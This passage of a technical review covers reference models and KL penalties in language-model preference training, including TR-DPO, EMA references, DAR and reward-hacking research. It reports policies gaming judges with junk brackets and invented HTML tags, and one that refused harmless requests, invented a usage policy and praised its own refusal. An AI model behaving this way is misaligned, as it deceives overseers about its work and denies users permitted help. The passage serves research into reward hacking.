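Gradient regularisation did well on AlpacaFarm, which supports the idea that flat regions are safer, and it also reduced the hacking of language-model judges on mathematics problems. But these results don't show that resets work because of flatness. On the summarisation task with Pythia-1B, resets reached 78.1%, while the best score for gradient regularisation in a set of single-seed runs was 58.4%, below even the fixed reference. Those runs may have been shorter, but if flatness were the whole reason for the gain from resets, gradient regularisation should have come closer, since it is designed to find flat regions. The evidence that resets can beat a smaller β on summarisation is stronger than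 the evidence for this explanation.

### TR-DPO

Resets have a more obvious use in DPO, which can give a pair very little weight while the policy still favours the rejected response. Copying the policy into the reference restores the pair's weight to 0.5, and training then pushes the policy to raise the odds of the preferred response above their level at the reset.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, introduced this method as TR-DPO, for "trust region". Its hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. Its soft update moves the reference part of the way at each update:

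θ_ref ← α θ + (1 − α) θ_ref,

where θ and θ_ref are the weights of the policy and the reference. They applied the same updates to IPO and KTO, two relatives of DPO that also use a reference.

"Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment" proposed TR-DPO, which updates the reference model during training, mainly because DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair. The lost probability goes to other text, which nobody has compared and which may be poor. The paper argues that the loss surface flattens as the weights of the pairs shrink, so training struggles to reverse the drop once it has begun, and that updating the reference model restores the curvature. Consistent with this, a TR-DPO policy gave higher probability to both preferred and rejected responses than a DPO policy at the same KL divergence from the SFT model.

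The gains were clearest for Llama-3-8B trained on UltraFeedback. The scores are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, for the same two kinds of starting model that Meng and colleagues used to compare DPO and SimPO.

| Method | Llama-3-8B base | Llama-3-8B instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.5 | 24.9 |
| DPO | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| TR-DPO, soft update, α = 0.8 | 27.3 | 43.5 |
| TR-DPO, hard update, τ = 32 | 27.7 | 42.8 |

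The base model gained more than nine points over DPO and scored well above SimPO. The instruct model gained only about three points over DPO and scored slightly below SimPO.

Gorbatovski and colleagues copied the set-up of Meng and colleagues' paper and took the DPO scores from it. They tried several values of α and τ and chose those that scored best on AlpacaEval 2 itself. This favours TR-DPO, but it can't explain the whole gain on the base model. With a hard update every 256 steps, the model scored 20.3, and the score rose steadily to 27.7 as the interval shortened to 32 steps. It fell slightly at 16, and shorter intervals made training unstable.

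The best interval was very different for the Pythia models. In dialogue with Pythia-2.8B, TR-DPO with an update every 64 steps lost to plain DPO, winning 29.6% of comparisons and losing 51.0%. With an update every 512 steps, it won 41.8% and lost 34.2%. Across all 18 combinations of three methods, three model sizes and two tasks, an interval of 512 steps beat the fixed reference in 15, while a soft update with α = 0.6 did so in 10.

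These wins are hard to credit entirely to the updates. The summarisation data contains 73,396 pairs, or about 573 steps at 128 pairs per batch. Updating every 512 steps therefore replaces the reference only once, with about 60 steps left and the learning rate almost at zero. Yet with Pythia-6.9B, IPO with this update won 52.5% of summarisation comparisons and lost 38.2%. Other differences between the training runs may account for part of that margin.

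The soft-update results are puzzling too. Gorbatovski and colleagues say they apply the soft update at every optimisation step. With α = 0.6, the reference would then trail the policy by less than two steps, much more closely than with a hard update every 64 steps. Yet in the dialogue experiments with Pythia-2.8B, the soft update beat DPO and the 64-step hard update lost badly. Perhaps the soft updates happened less often than described, or perhaps a smooth change is much safer than a sudden one. A developer who copies α from the paper should check how often the software applies the update.

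Ackermann and colleagues found that hard updates had almost no effect on DPO in their summarisation task. The four models scored 45.5%, 66.6%, 49.7% and 73.4% with updates, and 45.9%, 68.0%, 48.5% and 71.6% without them. They suggest this is because DPO has no separate reward model whose spikes a reset could help it avoid, but that would not explain the gains on Llama-3.

Updating the reference lengthened DPO training by only 3% to 4%, but developers can no longer calculate the reference's log-probabilities in advance.

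### Resets in long reasoning runs

Training on reasoning tasks can run for a long time because a program can easily check the answers. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) used resets for such training in *ProRL*. According to Ackermann and colleagues, they reset the reference when the reward had stopped rising, because the KL penalty grows until it outweighs the reward. Ackermann and colleagues doubt that reducing the penalty is the main benefit of resets, since a smaller β would also reduce it. However, their evidence comes from summarisation. On reasoning tasks with a reliable reward, letting the policy move further may account for more of the benefit.

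Some tasks require the policy to move far from its starting point. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, trained models that reason in English to reason in languages such as Thai and Korean. The reward gradually required a larger share of the new language, and each increase took the policy further from its SFT model. They found that the original KL constraint slowed the switch to the new language, so they reset the reference whenever the KL loss exceeded 0.2. With this kind of trigger, a policy that changes slowly keeps its reference for longer.

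In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO, which has no KL penalty. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 problems peaked at around step 140 and then fell, although its accuracy on the training problems kept rising. They resumed training from the peak checkpoint, using it as the reference for a K3 penalty. Accuracy still eventually fell at β = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, while at β = 1 it stayed stable but stopped improving. Using the original base model as the reference instead made performance deteriorate quickly, so an outdated reference can also do harm.

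Their method, ARMOR, uses the reference to supply examples instead of a penalty. Each group of responses from the policy also includes one correct response from the reference. The update then treats the data as if it came from a mixture of the two models, by replacing both the new and the old policy's probabilities in the clipped ratio with

α π + (1 − α) π_ref.

This widens the clipping range for tokens to which the reference assigns high probability. In 200 further steps, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 37.1% to 43.0%. For Qwen3-8B-Base, it rose from 37.0% to 48.1% in 220 steps. These figures slightly overstate the improvement, because Huang and colleagues also used AIME 2024 to choose which checkpoints to report. But accuracy on AIME 2025 also rose, by 2.9 and 6.4 points respectively.

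ARMOR worked without resets, but resetting the reference every 80, 120 or 160 steps led to a higher peak. The choice of starting checkpoint had a clearer effect. When training started from the step 200 checkpoint, after accuracy had dropped, ARMOR recovered the lost performance but reached a markedly lower peak than from step 140. Each run used the same checkpoint for its starting weights and its first reference, so the test can't show which of them caused the difference.

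These results may not carry over to KL penalties. ARMOR takes only correct answers from its reference, which filters out much of what a degraded model has learned, and a KL penalty has no such filter. If the policy has begun to repeat itself or exploit the reward model by the time of a reset, the new penalty will no longer discourage that behaviour and will make it harder to remove. Resetting to the best checkpoint on held-out data is therefore safer than resetting on a fixed schedule, if the developer can measure quality with something other than the training reward.

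### References that follow at a distance

An EMA reference moves a little at each step. Its update is

θ_ref ← η θ_ref + (1 − η) θ,

which is TR-DPO's soft update with η = 1 − α, but usually with η close to 1. Suppose the policy's weights change by the same amount v at every step. The gap between the policy and the reference then becomes η times the old gap plus v, and it settles at v/(1 − η). At η = 0.99 the reference trails by 100 steps' worth of change, and at η = 0.9 by 10.

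Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, work out how this gap interacts with the penalty. Close to the reference, the pull of a KL penalty is roughly proportional to the gap. Let κ be the fraction of the gap that the penalty would close in one step, which depends on the learning rate, β and how sensitive the model's outputs are to its weights. If the reward alone would move the policy by s per step, the gap settles at s/(1 − η + κ), and the policy moves at a speed of

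s (1 − η)/(1 − η + κ).

With a fixed reference, η is 1 and the speed falls to zero, so the policy stops where the penalty balances the reward. An EMA reference slows the policy but never stops it. With η = 0.99 and κ = 0.01, for example, the penalty halves the policy's speed. An EMA reference is also nearly as stable as a fixed one, because training becomes unstable when κ exceeds 1 + η, which is 1.99 in this example and 2 for a fixed reference.

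Zhang and Ba tested the EMA reference with GRPO on two kinds of task. One was mathematics, where a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model did better with the EMA reference than with a fixed one on all six benchmarks. Average accuracy rose from 50.3% to 52.8%, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 40.0% to 44.6%. The chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts also improved, so the gain did not come only from the model producing already common answers more reliably.

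In the other experiment, Qwen2.5-3B learned to answer questions with the help of a search engine. The table gives average accuracy on seven datasets.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5.9% |
| WARP | 10.6% |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 31.2% |
| GRPO, EMA reference | 34.8% |
| GRPO, EMA reference, top-k forward KL | 42.3% |

Changing the reference accounted for 3.6 of the 11.1 points gained. The other 7.5 came from top-k KL, which compares the two models' probabilities for the most likely next tokens at each position and estimates the contribution of the remaining tokens from a sample, instead of using only the token that the policy wrote. The method's headline results therefore overstate what an EMA reference can do by itself.

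In the top-k experiments, η = 0.99 worked best and beat a fixed reference, but the reference was updated only every ten steps. If the policy moved at a steady speed, the reference would eventually lag it by about 1,000 training steps, compared with about 100 if it were updated at every step. After 500 steps, the reference would have covered only about 21% of the distance the policy had, so in a short run it stays closer to the initial model than to the current policy. The effect of η therefore depends on the interval between updates and the length of the run.

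WARP, from Ramé and colleagues (2024), had already used an EMA reference in RLHF. It also merges separately trained policies and moves the result partway back towards the initial model. Zhang and Ba attribute its poor score to the penalty, which WARP applies to the whole response by subtracting it from the reward. Each token is then also penalised for any divergence later in the response, and these penalties add up over long chains of reasoning. The EMA reference helped when the penalty was applied to each token in the loss.

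That explanation is hard to reconcile with Shah and colleagues' finding that a penalty in the reward produced better mathematics models than K3 in the loss. WARP's other components may have contributed to its failure. The settings may have too, since WARP was not designed for search tasks. Its score of 10.6% is therefore weak evidence of how well it works on the tasks it was designed for.

### Penalising distance from two models

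A further option is to keep the first model as a reference and add the current policy as another. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, use the penalty

β [α KL(π, π₀) + (1 − α) KL(π, π_t)],

where π₀ is the initial model and π_t is the policy at the start of the current update. As with any sum of reverse KLs, the effective reference is a weighted geometric mean, here of π₀ and π_t. It moves as the policy moves, but π₀ continues to pull it back.

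The strength of that pull follows from the odds rule. If each round reached its optimum and the rewards stayed the same, the policy's log-odds after many rounds would exceed the initial model's by the reward gap divided by αβ. This is the same optimum as for a fixed reference with a coefficient of αβ. With β = 0.05 and α = 0.1, values that He and colleagues used in their tests, the coefficient is 0.005. So in theory the additional penalty changes how the policy develops during training, but the final policy still depends on the initial model as long as α is above zero. Their algorithm rescales the rewards in each batch, so this is only a rough guide to its behaviour.

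They justify the method differently, arguing that PPO's clipping and its penalty from π₀ together leave the policy less room to change the further π_t moves from π₀. But π_t always satisfies both constraints, and clipping doesn't limit the total movement over many updates. A simpler explanation is that the penalty from π₀ is weaker when α is small.

Their most direct test added the second penalty to PPO on a dialogue task. Ordinary PPO beat the initial model in 80.9% of comparisons. PPO with both penalties beat it in 88.4%, or 90.4% when they also kept the clipping. These two versions beat ordinary PPO in 58.5% and 60.4% of direct comparisons.

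Their full method, DAR, replaces the reinforcement learning update with weighted supervised fine-tuning. The policy writes several responses to each prompt and then trains on them, with each response weighted by

(π₀/π_t)^α exp(A/β),

where A is the response's reward minus the average for that prompt. The exponential favours good responses, and the other factor gives less weight to those that have become more likely than they were under the initial model. Starting from Qwen2-7B, DAR beat the initial model in 92.4% of comparisons on average over three tasks, against 85.2% for GRPO. Most of the difference came from summarisation, where the scores were 98.3% and 83.0%. On the task of giving harmless answers they were almost equal, at 85.8% and 85.5%.

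DAR's weighted training contributed to its lead over GRPO, so that lead does not measure what the second reference adds. When He and colleagues optimised the same objective with a standard reinforcement learning update, the reward collapsed during training, and PPO with two penalties varied much more between seeds than DAR did.

He and colleagues also plot reward against KL for different values of β, and DAR gets more reward than the other methods at the same KL. But the KL plotted for DAR is the weighted sum of the two divergences, whereas for the other methods it is the divergence from the initial model. The current policy is always close to its last version, so the divergence between those two is nearly zero. If α is 0.1, a policy 50 nats from the initial model therefore appears at about 5 nats. This means the plot can't show that DAR gets more reward for the same amount of drift.

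### How far the policy drifts

When rewards lie between 0 and R and the reference is fixed, the optimal policy diverges from the reference by at most R/β nats. Each reset raises this limit, which is iR/β after i ideal rounds. With R = 1 and β = 0.3, it is 3.3 nats after one round and 20 after six. An EMA reference has no fixed limit either, because the policy keeps moving as long as the reward pushes it. Each penalty still controls how fast the policy changes, but many small, acceptable changes can add up to a large drift from the model that people originally evaluated. DAR avoids this in theory when α is above zero, and WARP's return towards the initial model also limits the drift.

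Drift from the initial model is not always harmful. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on dialogue at several values of β and had GPT-4 score the answers for qualities such as coherence, helpfulness and harmlessness. At small divergences from the SFT model, fixed and updated references gave similar quality. As the divergence grew, quality fell sooner with a fixed reference, while policies with updated references diverged further and reached a higher peak quality. In Ackermann and colleagues' summarisation experiments, resetting the reference also gave a higher gold reward at the same divergence from the initial model. KL divergence from the initial model is therefore a poor measure of damage when the training methods differ.

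There are also signs that extreme settings do harm. With a soft update and β = 0.01, the lowest value tested, the model trained by Gorbatovski et al. began to repeat words. When He et al. reduced α in steps, DAR's performance rose and its responses grew longer. Their best setting gave the initial model only a small weight. At α = 0, where the initial model has no influence, responses became unnecessarily long and 8% never reached an end-of-response token, which He et al. describe as reward hacking.

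These checks used prompts like those in training, so they would probably miss the loss of an ability that those prompts don't exercise. A developer who resets the reference can keep the first reference model on disk and use it every few hundred steps to score a sample of the policy's responses. This takes very little compute and estimates the policy's total divergence from that first model. The developer can also save the policy at those steps and test whether it has kept its older abilities.

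## Whether the reference prevents reward hacking, and why some training drops it

A KL penalty slows training and can lower the final reward. Developers accept this mainly to prevent reward hacking, in which the policy raises the proxy reward without raising the true reward. In published experiments, the penalty has kept some runs from collapsing, but in others the policy hacked the reward about as badly with it as without it. Many developers of reasoning models and agents now leave the penalty out because they want faster learning and have rewards that are harder to hack.

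### Where the proxy reward is reliable

The penalty can keep the policy where the reward model is accurate if the reward model was trained on responses generated by the reference. Ackermann and colleagues did this in their experiments on general instructions, where they sampled the compared pairs from the SFT model and used the same model as the reference for the penalty.

The argument is weaker when other models wrote the responses used to train the judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained language models to score responses from a pool of other models. They then used these judges to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, measuring any KL penalty from the original Llama. If the pool's answers were mostly long and Llama's mostly short, the penalty would keep the policy close to responses of a kind that was rare in the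 judge's training data. A varied pool may still produce a judge that is accurate on a wide range of text, but the divergence from Llama is then a poor measure of whether the policy has left that range. Some judges rely on written instructions alone, so there are no training comparisons for the policy to stay close to, and the reference can only keep its text ordinary.

A reference can fail to prevent reward hacking even if it generated every compared response, because a judge can be accurate on typical responses and wrong about rare ones. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple case in which the reference generates a good response 99.9% of the time and a bad one 0.1% of the time. The true reward is 0 for a good response and −1 for a bad one, but the judge gives bad responses 0.5. On samples from the reference, the judge appears very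 accurate, with a mean squared error of about 0.002. The odds rule gives the share of bad responses under the optimal policy.

| β | Bad responses |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 12.9% |
| 0.05 | 95.7% |

At β = 0.05, almost all of the policy's responses are bad, yet its divergence from the reference is only 6.4 nats. A larger β would have prevented this, but the developer could not have known to use one from the judge's accuracy on the reference's responses.

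Dandapanthula and colleagues prefer to correct the judge, using human labels on responses that the policy might favour after training instead of on the reference's typical responses. In their simple model, each label corrects the score of only one response. If there are 1,000 different bad responses, about 20,000 labels on the favoured responses are enough to correct all of them with 95% probability. With 1.9 million labels on the reference's own responses, about 150 bad responses would still be uncorrected on average, and at β = 0.05 those would make up about three-quarters of the policy's output. Real corrections generalise to other responses, so far fewer labels should be needed in practice. The researchers also tested the method on writing clinical notes and on a task designed to invite sycophancy. Labels chosen by their method reduced reward hacking, while labels on the base model's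 responses left it in place.

### Experiments with and without the penalty

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) established the usual test, in which a "gold" reward model replaces human raters. The gold model labels the training data for the proxy reward model and scores the policy's outputs, as in Ackermann and colleagues' summarisation experiments. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold reward rose and then fell. Adding a KL penalty didn't improve the gold reward at a given divergence. In that set-up the penalty acted like early stopping and could keep the policy from moving too far.

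Liu and colleagues repeated the test with recent models. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, and the training judges were versions of Qwen3 with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. When the training judge scored responses without reasoning first, most policies eventually received its maximum score of 9, while their scores from the gold judge fell. A larger training judge raised the peak gold score and delayed the fall, but didn't prevent it.

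For the largest of these judges, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with β set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The policy hacked the reward in a similar way at every value. This is good evidence against relying on a small penalty, but even 0.1 was a weak penalty in this set-up. GRPO divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, so a gap of one standard deviation counts as 1 even if the raw scores differ by only a tenth of a point. By the odds rule, a gap of 1 at β = 0.1 multiplies the higher-scoring response's odds by about 22,000. At some larger β the hacking would have stopped, if only because the policy could hardly change.

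Ackermann and colleagues found a much larger effect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5. The reward came either from a program that checked the answer or from a judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which saw the correct answer and scored the response from 1 to 5. Both setups also rewarded correct formatting. The table gives the share of test problems solved after training. Gradient regularisation, which steers training towards flat regions, again replaces the penalty.

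| Regularisation | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B | Program, 0.5B | Program, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Without regularisation, the judge's scores kept rising while the policy filled its answers with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger model eventually solved almost no problems. The penalty prevented this collapse, but the model still solved 17 percentage points fewer problems than it did with the program and the same penalty. The penalty improved the smaller model's result by 3.5 points, about as much as results varied between random seeds. With the program, which was much harder to exploit, the penalty lowered the smaller model's result by 8 points and made almost no difference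 to the larger one. Ackermann and colleagues used β = 0.05 throughout these experiments without tuning it, so a better value might have helped more.

Differences in the kind of hacking probably explain part of the disagreement with Liu and colleagues. A string of 50 strange symbols, each with a probability of one in a thousand under the reference, adds about 345 nats to the KL divergence if the policy writes it every time. At β = 0.05, that subtracts about 17 units of reward, while the judge's score could add at most 2 and formatting at most 3. A flattering sentence that adds 10 nats subtracts only 0.5 units. A penalty should therefore prevent gibberish well but do little to prevent hacks in fluent prose.

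The two groups also used different versions of GRPO. Ackermann and colleagues left out the division by the standard deviation, so the policy updates shrink as the responses' scores converge. In the usual version, small differences in score continue to affect the policy as much as large ones. Training length may also matter, since Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps.

Much of the apparent conflict with Gao and colleagues arises because the GSM8K table reports the final policy from each run, not the best one reached during training. In the unregularised run with the smaller model, accuracy peaked early and then declined, so a developer with a trustworthy test could have stopped at the peak and perhaps matched the accuracy achieved with the KL penalty.

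Ackermann and colleagues provide better evidence that the penalty can do more than early stopping. In their AlpacaFarm runs on general instructions, they used a reward model trained on the reference's own responses and stopped early according to the win rate, both with and without a penalty. The penalty still added 4 to 9 points. Some of that lead may come from trying several values of β and keeping the best, but they tried only two for the largest model, where the lead was widest.

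A gold judge can also fail, and its scores can rise without the answers getting better, which limits what we can learn from such experiments. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama with judges that reasoned before scoring, the gold judge's scores rose steadily because the policy had learned to refuse harmless requests, invent a usage policy that forbade them, and then praise its own refusal. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred this policy to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard. These runs had no KL penalty, so they don't show whether one would have helped.

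### Errors that are rare but enormous

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model makes very large errors often enough. They treat the proxy reward as the sum of the true reward and an error, and ask how quickly the probability of a value shrinks as the value grows. It shrinks at least exponentially in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, but more slowly than any exponential in a heavy-tailed one, which makes extreme values more likely, though still rare.

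Suppose a response from the reference has an error above t with probability 1/t³, for every t of at least 1. A policy can copy the reference, except that it produces a response with an error above t with probability 1/t. This raises the average proxy reward by about 1.5, whatever t is.

| Error above | Probability under the reference | Probability under the policy | Divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
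| 100 | 1 in a million | 1% | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10¹² | 0.01% | 0.002 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.0001% | 0.00003 |

The same gain in reward requires less divergence as the errors become larger and rarer. With a large enough t, a policy can reach any average reward at any divergence above zero. Its true reward hardly changes, because nearly all its responses are the same as the reference's. No β prevents this, and because the sum Z(x) in the formula for the optimal policy is infinite, no optimal policy exists. This does not happen when the errors have a light tail. If the probability of an error above t were e^(−t), a gain of about 1 would require 0.94 nats of divergence at t = 100, and the requirement would approach 1 nat as t grew.

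Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the average true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as β falls. But independence is a strong assumption. If only mediocre responses can have large errors, very high scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses, even when the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence of this kind explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall.

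Tests of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, found no clear sign of heavy tails. The larger model's scores on text from Llama-7B-chat were close to normally distributed. The tests also included a search for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02 while adding 13 nats of KL divergence, so it was no use for reward hacking under a KL penalty. Such a search can cover only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it can't rule out heavy tails.

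The obvious remedy is to cap the reward, but Kwa and colleagues warn that this can introduce another error when the true reward is heavy-tailed. For example, a trading program whose reward stops changing beyond a certain profit or loss has no incentive to seek larger profits or avoid larger losses. This objection is weaker for scoring chat responses. But a cap isn't enough to prevent hacking, since the judges used by Liu and colleagues could give at most 9 points and the policies still hacked them.

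Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that ordinary training may never find the policies in their proof. Training can only reinforce responses that the policy samples, and a response with a probability of one in 10¹² will not appear by chance. The result is more worrying for future systems that can deliberately search for errors in their reward.

### A reference that imitates people

Keeping a policy close to a model of human behaviour can fail to prevent actions that people would never take, even if the model is an ideal imitator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) explains why. The imitator has only seen people in some situations. In a new one, it must give some probability to actions that people would never take, because it has no evidence to rule them out. A policy trained on a reward can then choose those actions.

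Training an imitator keeps the forward KL from people to imitator small, and the penalty keeps the reverse KL from policy to imitator small, but together they place no limit on the divergence from policy to people. Suppose that people would never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. A policy that always takes that action has a divergence of only 4.6 nats from the imitator but an infinite divergence from people.

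A policy can also incur most of the KL penalty early in a conversation. If the imitator assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a speaker saying nothing from now on, a policy that stays silent incurs a total penalty of about 6.9 nats. After a few silent turns, the imitator assigns a high probability to continued silence, so further silence adds almost nothing, and a conversation ten times as long has nearly the same total penalty.

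Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an imitator that gives weight to every computable explanation of its data, and more weight to shorter ones. After an event that has never happened before, some policy gets nearly the highest possible reward while diverging only slightly from the imitator, provided that the event and the goal are simple to describe. More training data barely helps, because the simplest events that have not yet happened become more complex only extremely slowly as data accumulates.

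To see whether a real language model behaves this way, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher talking to a student. Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained model without fine-tuning, wrote the student's replies and served as the reference. The reward was the positive sentiment of each student reply, with an empty reply counting as neutral and earning 0.5. The researchers had trouble finding a fixed β that worked, because either the agent found a rewarding strategy and the penalty became too small to matter, or the penalty prevented it from learning. They therefore limited the agent's total divergence in each conversation to a fixed amount.

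With 20 nats of KL divergence, the teacher learned to say nothing, which usually made the student say nothing too. It also changed from double to single line spacing, which let more empty replies fit into the conversation. Most of the divergence came from the first few turns. With 10 nats, the teacher followed the same strategy only some of the time. GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained model's transcripts to the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat agent's in 89%. In longer conversations with the same total divergence, the 20-nat agent was silent even more often. A low average divergence per token therefore does not guarantee that behaviour has stayed the same.

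To always do something that the reference does about once in 22,000 conversations, a policy needs a divergence of 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers are silent even that often. The experiment supports the idea that a policy can switch to a simple habit with little divergence, but it doesn't test the whole theory. Silence's simplicity didn't come from earning a high reward, and that link matters to the proof. The reference was also a pretrained model, which was trained on many kinds of broken transcripts. Silence might require a much larger divergence from an SFT model, and the experiment would be easy to repeat with one.

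They propose a more cautious reference, which keeps a set of plausible models of the people it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. If three models give an action probabilities of 10%, 2% and 0%, the reference gives it 0%. The probabilities may then add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help. As long as the set includes a correct model of the people, a policy's divergence from the reference is at least as large as its divergence from the people, so limiting its divergence from the reference also limits its divergence from the people.

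This is an extreme version of combining several references so that each can rule something out. Nobody yet knows how to compute it for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a failure could be catastrophic. Even an exact version would sometimes stop to ask for help, and would lose some of the ability that comes from acting unlike people.

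### The reference's own mix of right and wrong answers

A policy can hack the reward with ordinary text. A program that checks answers may accept some wrong ones, and the reference may already produce them. Suppose the reference answers a question correctly 20% of the time and gives a wrong answer that the program accepts 5% of the time. Both answers earn a reward of 1, so by the odds rule the optimal policy keeps their ratio at four to one for every β, and the penalty doesn't change the share of accepted answers that are wrong. As β approaches zero, the policy answers correctly 80% of the time and gives the accepted wrong answer 20% of the time.

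In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) use this known result as a baseline and study how real training departs from it. They trained a very small transformer, without a penalty, on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the checking program accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

| Problems that accept the same wrong answer | Accepted answers that were wrong | Correct answers |
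|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.8% | 44.1% |
| 1 of 64 | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| All 64 | 16.0% | 84.0% |

The difference arises because all the problems share weights. When a wrong answer earns a reward on only one problem, training on the others lowers its probability on that problem too. When it earns a reward on every problem, training on each one helps to raise its probability on the rest. In a control where every problem had its own parameters, the number of problems that rewarded the answer made almost no difference.

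The rise to 16.0% is uncertain, because the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%. But at three times the learning rate, the wrong share rose by 60 percentage points on average. The pattern held under three training methods, at every learning rate where training didn't diverge.

A penalty that held the policy to its theoretical optimum would therefore have prevented the worst outcome here, but it would also have preserved wrong answers that training without the penalty removed. Which effect matters more depends on whether the checker's mistakes are isolated or match an error that the model makes everywhere. Li and colleagues recommend first fixing the mistakes that match such an error. Two corrections that removed the same number of the checker's mistakes led to final accuracies that differed by as much as 38 points.

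A developer who keeps a penalty can also compare possible references this way, by sampling answers from each, keeping those that the program accepts, and having people check how many are wrong. A reference that is slightly less accurate overall may be the better choice if fewer of its accepted answers are wrong.

### Recipes without a reference

Developers who drop the reference model seldom base the decision on tests of whether it prevents reward hacking. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a large open-weight model from Z.ai, says the team removed the KL term "to accelerate RL improvement". The statement concerns the stage that trains reasoning in mathematics, science and code, where judge models and other automatic evaluation systems mark each answer pass or fail. A later stage uses learned reward models for qualities such as empathy, and the usual argument for a KL penalty is stronger there.

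Lambert links dropping the penalty to the kind of reward. Checkable rewards are much harder to over-optimise than reward models, so the penalty is less useful and its drawbacks are harder to justify. Checkable rewards can still be over-optimised, as the multiplication experiment shows. Li and colleagues also cite test suites that accept programs which pass only the visible tests.

When agents are trained on long tasks, differences between the probabilities used to generate text and those used to compute updates build up and can destabilise training. Large training systems use one program to generate text quickly and another to compute the updates, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. Some of the text may also come from weights that are several updates old. Lambert argues that in such training, drift from the distribution that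 generated the samples causes more failures than drift from the initial model.

The GLM-5 team deals with this by dividing each token's probability in the training program by its probability in the generating program. If the ratio is below 1/2 or above 2, the token has no effect on the update. For example, a token with probabilities of 0.25 and 0.10 has a ratio of 2.5, so it is excluded. The report writes this limit as β = 2, but this β is not a KL coefficient. Like PPO's clipping, the method limits the mismatch in each update but not how far the policy eventually moves from its starting point. GLM-5's training ends with another kind of anchor, distillation across the earlier stages, which restores abilities that later ones had weakened.

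*TMax* (2026), by Ivison, Yin and colleagues, is a recipe for training agents that work in a computer's command line. Its 9-billion-parameter model solved 33% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, more than much larger models from earlier work. Training rewarded only the final outcome. Lambert, one of the authors, says they tested a KL penalty. A small one made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so they set β to 0. The instability grew worse in tasks with more than ten turns and was absent in those with fewer than five.

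That measurement is useful, but it measures stability rather than reward hacking. A lower reward is clearly worse when the reward measures real success on the task. When the reward comes from a reward model, a lower reward could also mean that the policy was exploiting fewer of the model's errors.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) lists reinforcement learning among the highlights of the model's later training. According to Lambert, the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 use no KL penalty and no reference model. But Ackermann and colleagues cite a 2025 Kimi report as an example of training that kept the penalty for stability. They may mean an earlier model, or a penalty measured against a recent version of the policy.

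Some researchers who train with judges have also dropped the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues left it out of their main experiments because it hadn't improved results, though their policies went on to hack every judge that scored without reasoning. Preference-training methods such as SimPO and ORPO have no reference model.

Clear examples of current recipes with a fixed reference are harder to find among large models. According to Lambert, Open Instruct, the training code behind the Olmo models, has a fixed β of 0.05, but this is a default setting and may not be what its developers use. Ackermann and colleagues list the 2025 Olmo report among those that dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. The penalty remains common in research on reward models, where they tried values between 0.03 and 0.15 with a fixed reference. Other researchers have kept the penalty but reset the reference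 during long runs.

A team can also keep the reference to measure divergence without penalising the policy for it. Lambert shows a run on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model with β set to 0 and divergence from the initial model still recorded over about a million responses. The divergence rose at first and then fluctuated while the reward kept climbing. Lambert considers this pattern healthy, but says a very large divergence usually means a bug or a broken model.

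## Forgetting and behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

The KL penalty compares the policy with the reference only on responses that the policy generates to the training prompts. It affects behaviour on other inputs only through the network's weights, which all inputs share. On those inputs, the policy may lose skills it had before training, the new behaviour may generalise too little or too far, and the reference itself may be a poor guide.

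### What a small divergence on the training prompts can hide

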